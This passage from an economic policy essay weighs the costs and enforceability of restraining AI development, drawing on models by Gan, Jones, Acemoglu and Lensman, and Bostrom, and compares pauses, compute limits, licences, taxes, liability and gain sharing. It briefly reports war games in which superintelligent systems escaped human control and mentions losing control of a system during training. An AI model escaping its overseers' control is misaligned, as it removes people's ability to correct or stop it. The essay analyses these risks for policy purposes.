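Koonin also argues that voters wouldn't put up with restraint for long. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, but holding back AI would slow progress on cancer drugs, crop yields and productivity. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all press for it to end. This objection applies much more to a complete halt than to Plan A, under which people would get most of these benefits from systems as capable as human experts.

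Koonin concludes that the United States should try to stay ahead, and that slowing Western development without slowing everyone else's would amount to strategic surrender. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends so much on American ideas that an American slowdown would slow China too. In Gan's model, a leader that paused alone could wait up to 12 months before the follower passed it, assuming that four fifths of the follower's progress came from copying.

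Koonin does favour narrow agreements to ban attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and AI that designs biological or chemical weapons. Such bans would be easier to keep because the two countries would give up little that is useful, but they would have almost no effect on the general race between them.

### Would governments that feared AI still cheat?

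*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects Koonin's assumption that whoever builds the most advanced AI will benefit from it. It argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so building one would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that understood this would have no more reason to cheat than to start a nuclear war. The companion concedes that some governments might take the risk if they thought AI had a 95 percent chance of making them rich and powerful and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

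In Gan's example, a country that cheats alone faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. By his formula, cheating stops being worthwhile once that chance passes 34 percent, even if inspectors never discover anything. If the value of control doubles, the threshold rises to 43 percent. However large that value becomes, the threshold never exceeds 55 percent, because a country that keeps the agreement already has half of it. An agreement could therefore survive any amount of growth if both governments thought catastrophe was likely enough.

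If only one side fears a race, an agreement could be harder to keep. A government that thinks a race would probably end in disaster has little reason to join one, even after it catches its rival cheating, so a less worried rival could take advantage of it. In Gan's example, the threat to restart the race isn't credible if the government believes a race carries more than a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan finds the same problem when he uses risks from his simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At first, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation becomes possible in month 6.1, but rising monitoring costs end it in month 10.4.

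Governments might also become convinced too late. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games. The players representing the United States and China have often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a superintelligent system had escaped control.

Besides relying on fear, the companion to the book calls for strict monitoring, and for signatories to use military force if a government insists on building superintelligence. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

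Plan A's switches would let a frightened government disable its rival's new data centres, which would be less dangerous than going to war or resuming its own research and starting a new race. The penalty would grow with the economy that depended on those data centres. But that means each government would be giving its main rival the power to cause an economic collapse, and would have to trust the rival to use it only after real cheating.

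## How much growth is worth giving up for safety, and which policies follow?

Gan's model takes the value of AI and the chance of catastrophe as given. But whether a government should pay for restraint depends on how much growth it would give up to reduce that chance. Economists have tried to estimate this from the trade-offs people already make between money and danger.

### When is faster growth worth a risk of extinction?

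In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones imagines an AI that, for each year people use it, raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He made up both numbers to illustrate the trade-off.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing all future years is then as bad as consuming 6 percent less in each of them. The AI adds 10 percent, so it is worth using. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent and nobody should start. In general, people should keep using the AI as long as

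$$\delta\,v(c) \le g$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly risk, $g$ is the growth that the AI brings, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

As people get richer, $v(c)$ rises, because they have more to lose and another purchase adds less. How fast it rises depends on $\theta$ from the earlier interest-rate formula, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If $\theta$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If $\theta$ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, that ceiling is only a sixth above the well-being of an average American today.

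The table assumes a yearly risk of 1 percent. The rows for 30 percent growth apply Jones's formula to a case he doesn't consider.

| Growth from AI | $\theta$ | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | after 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 10% | 2 | after 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 10% | 3 | after 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4% |
| 30% | 1 | after 80 years | 26 billion times | 55% |
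| 30% | 2 | after 5 years | 4.4 times | 4.8% |
| 30% | 3 | after 2.6 years | 2.2 times | 2.5% |

If $\theta$ is 2 or more, tripling the growth rate hardly changes the total risk worth taking. The growth rate matters more when deciding whether to start at all. An average American should refuse any yearly risk above 1.7 percent if the AI brings 10 percent growth, and above 5 percent if it brings 30 percent.

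Poorer people should accept more risk in exchange for growth. With $\theta$ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should go ahead with AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent. A restriction that suits rich countries may therefore look too strict to poor ones.

### What if AI also lengthens lives?

Jones then considers a risk that people take once, when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, growth speeds up, and medical advances may halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

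The next table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. The columns for 10 percent growth and infinite consumption are Jones's results, and the others come from his equation.

| $\theta$ | 10% growth | 30% growth | Infinite consumption at once | Longer lives, no extra growth | Longer lives and 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 63% | 93% | 28% | 77% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 26% | 30% |
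| 3 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 25% | 27% |

Longer lives justify accepting an extinction risk of about 25 percent whatever the value of $\theta$, because medicine and extinction both affect how long people live. Extra consumption doesn't lengthen lives, so the risk it justifies depends on how quickly its value falls as people get richer, which $\theta$ measures. With $\theta$ at 2, even infinite wealth wouldn't justify an 8 percent risk.

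If these preferences are about right, medical progress is a much better reason to take risks with AI than explosive growth is. A restriction that exempted medical AI would then sacrifice much less than its effect on output suggests, provided that specialised systems could deliver most of the medical progress. Nobody knows whether they could, and the halved death rate is assumed rather than forecast.

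Giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's example with infinite consumption and $\theta$ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because a vast number of future people benefit from longer lives. Jones also counts a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many would consider extinction far worse.

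The model's largest omission is that safety research might lower the risk if people waited. In the model, they can only take a fixed risk or refuse it. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include the option of a pause. His published table of the best pauses contained a coding error, and the 2025 correction showed that some pause was worthwhile in certain cases.

### Adopting AI gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each industry can keep its old methods or switch to new ones that are more productive and improve faster. If a disaster reveals the harm, some industries will be unable to switch back. For example, the paper suggests that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

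An industry should adopt the technology when

$$\text{extra output now} > \mu\,\lambda\,\eta \times \text{loss from being stuck with it}$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that the technology is harmful, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology would cause its disaster, and $\eta$ is the chance that the industry can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers $\mu$, so more industries should adopt. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

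Their most surprising result is that faster growth can be a reason to adopt the new technology more slowly. Suppose it is twice as productive as the old one, $\mu$ and $\eta$ are both 50 percent and $\lambda$ is 10 percent. Future output is discounted at 5 percent a year, and the old technology improves by 1 percent a year. If the new technology improves by 2 percent a year, an industry should adopt it unless the harm after a disaster would exceed the industry's output by more than 22.5 percent. If it improves by 4 percent a year, that margin falls to 7.5 percent. The margin falls because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

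This result supports limits on using AI more than limits on developing it. In the model, the technology keeps improving even if nobody uses it, so an industry that waits ten years starts with a much better version. A ban on training would hold back that improvement. The model also assumes that the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, which rules out permanent growth of 30 percent at any normal discount rate. Finally, it assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however little they use the technology, which may overstate how much they would learn by waiting.

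### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He estimates that they might live another 1,400 years if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

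Waiting is often better than launching at once, because safety research can lower the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5 percent), $m_1$ is the rate after a success (0.07 percent), and $r$ is how fast the risk is falling. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

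| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The short waits depend on the enormous gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years to life, the same formula would give a wait of almost 11 years instead of eight months.

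Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent. This reading is only partly fair, since Bostrom recommends waiting nearly ten years in some cases and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. The more serious problem is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, as he acknowledges. They would lose everything if humanity went extinct, but very little from a delay of a few years. Bostrom estimates what a selfish person alive today might want, but many people also care about what happens after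 they die.

### How the policies compare

The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Policy | Growth forgone | Incentive to evade | How long enforcement could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of one or two years | A delay, which is costly during a boom | Strong but brief | Probably the whole pause |
| Compute threshold | Small if only the largest runs are banned | Strong for leading developers | A few years |
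| Licences for particular uses | Small unless they cover most work | Moderate | Decades, where the use is visible |
| Tax on compute | Depends on the rate | No more than the tax saved | While few factories make AI chips |
| Liability for harm | Small if AI does little harm | Low for companies that can pay | Indefinitely, if courts can trace the harm |
| Sharing gains with countries that comply | None | Reduces it | As long as the sharing continues |

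A compute threshold has to keep falling as algorithms improve, which is why the table gives it only a few years.

A country that limits its AI risk alone can also make the world less safe. When Gan simulates a leader that limits its own monthly risk while a follower races, the leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the overall chance of one rises. The leader slows down late in development, so the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems.

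Licences for particular uses avoid most of these difficulties. A regulator can inspect a hospital or a bank without knowing where every chip is, and cheaper computing doesn't make either harder to find. If governments can't set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman favour keeping a new technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. But licences don't stop a developer from losing control of a system during training, or a criminal from using AI without a licence.

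Evading a tax on compute is much less profitable than evading a ban. Someone who avoids a 25 percent tax saves a quarter of the price of a chip, while Chinese buyers have paid 1.5 to 6 times the American price for servers they couldn't buy legally. In the digital-worker model, a 25 percent tax would lower growth from 30 to about 26 percent. The tax would do little for safety by itself, because at the earlier rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, the cost of a given training run would fall enough to offset it in about two months.

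A single tax rate treats harmless and dangerous uses of AI alike. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning together with restrictions on particular industries.

Liability lets companies decide how to avoid harm. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. But liability deters too little when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a project would earn 500 million dollars but has a 1 percent chance of causing 100 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 1 billion, more than the project would earn, so it should stop. But a company worth 10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is 100 million and it will go ahead.

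Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge for the rest of the risk or refuse to cover it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect insuring AI's work to become a valuable business. They argue that companies will otherwise profit from releasing unchecked work while everyone shares the danger. Neither insurance nor liability can deal with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

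Sharing the gains is the only policy in the table that makes the others easier to enforce. Suppose each country in Gan's example got an extra benefit worth 0.5 from the agreement, such as medicines and cheap access to approved AI systems, and lost that benefit if inspectors caught it cheating. By his formula, the discovery rate needed at the start would fall from 3.2 to 2.5 percent a month. Each country would also be willing to spend a third more on inspections. Cooperation would then last almost all of a three-year pause, instead of ending in month 19.

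Sharing medicines and income rewards countries for complying with limits on AI without helping anyone cheat. Sharing chips and research methods also rewards compliance, but it would speed up a secret AI project.

### Why a short restriction is easier to enforce

A ban that ends soon gives an evader less to gain. Suppose a forbidden model takes a year to build and then earns its owner an extra 1 billion dollars a year until the ban ends. If the ban lasts two years, the owner gains 1 billion. By Becker's formula, with a fine of 1.5 billion, a 40 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the owner. If the ban lasts ten years, the gain is 9 billion and the chance of detection has to be 86 percent.

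A short ban is also easier for inspectors to enforce. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today will, after about two years, need too few chips for satellites to find it reliably. A two-year ban could therefore rely on methods that mostly exist, while a permanent one would need methods that nobody has invented or that few people would tolerate.

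Even good enforcement fails eventually if it has to work forever. If evaders had a 5 percent chance of success each year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10 percent over two years and 64 percent over 20.

Much of the benefit of a pause may also come early. The AI Futures Project judges that careful regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan fits his model to this judgement by treating the cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. If safety research continued at the same rate, a second year would bring the chance down to roughly 16 percent and a third to about 6 percent, ignoring any danger from existing systems during the pause. These figures rest on forecasters' opinions, so they only illustrate how the benefit of each extra year could shrink.

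Governments could use the time to build defences that keep working after the ban ends. Jones warns that someone could hack a virology laboratory using AI that excels at software engineering. Protecting such laboratories, and finding flaws in banking software before attackers do, would make later AI systems less dangerous even if enforcement then failed. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay on regulating AI, argues that governments should now build up their ability to govern AI, because they risk writing bad rules if they act too early and losing control if they act too late.

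A short pause has problems too. If total AI chip capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would be about five times as large after two years, and AI progress could jump when the pause ended. A one-year head start might also be worth far more than a year's profit if it brought a lasting military advantage. And a pause would lose most of its benefit if it began before anyone knew which defences to build.

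### The case against restriction

The strongest argument for moving fast is that people are dying now. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI could halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean about 31 million more deaths, equal to 0.4 percent of the world's population. By the number of lives alone, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

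If survivors would live for 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, people who die during the delay lose much more. If the risk starts at 20 percent, a one-year delay has to cut it by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. The loss from a delay is probably smaller than this implies, because new treatments need trials and take years to reach most patients. But supporters of a pause still need a reason to think it would reduce the risk enough to offset that loss, and nobody has measured how much safer AI becomes in a year.

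Lost income matters most to people who have little. When output per person rises fourfold, an American on an average income can buy a larger house, while a poor farmer can afford clean water and schooling. Restrictions on AI would delay both gains, and governments in rich countries would probably decide the length of the delay for poor countries too.

Pauses can also backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including research moving to less careful countries, exemptions that turn AI into a military project, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. The surveillance needed to enforce a long ban could help a government become totalitarian. He thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one in which a leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, since this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. In early 2026 he estimated that the leaders were only a few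 months ahead, so such a pause would be short.

These objections are strongest against broad bans with no end date, and weaker against licences for dangerous uses or a pause of a year or two that exempts existing systems and medical research.

### Where governments and companies stand

American policy in late 2026 relies mostly on promises from AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026), but neither promise limits what the companies can build.

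Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord barely slows the companies' growth, but a company that breaks it risks only its reputation.

The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks have not yet set limits on either country, so there is nothing to inspect. The American rules with real penalties are still the export controls, which Washington tightened in November. They mainly restrict what China can buy, not what American companies can build.
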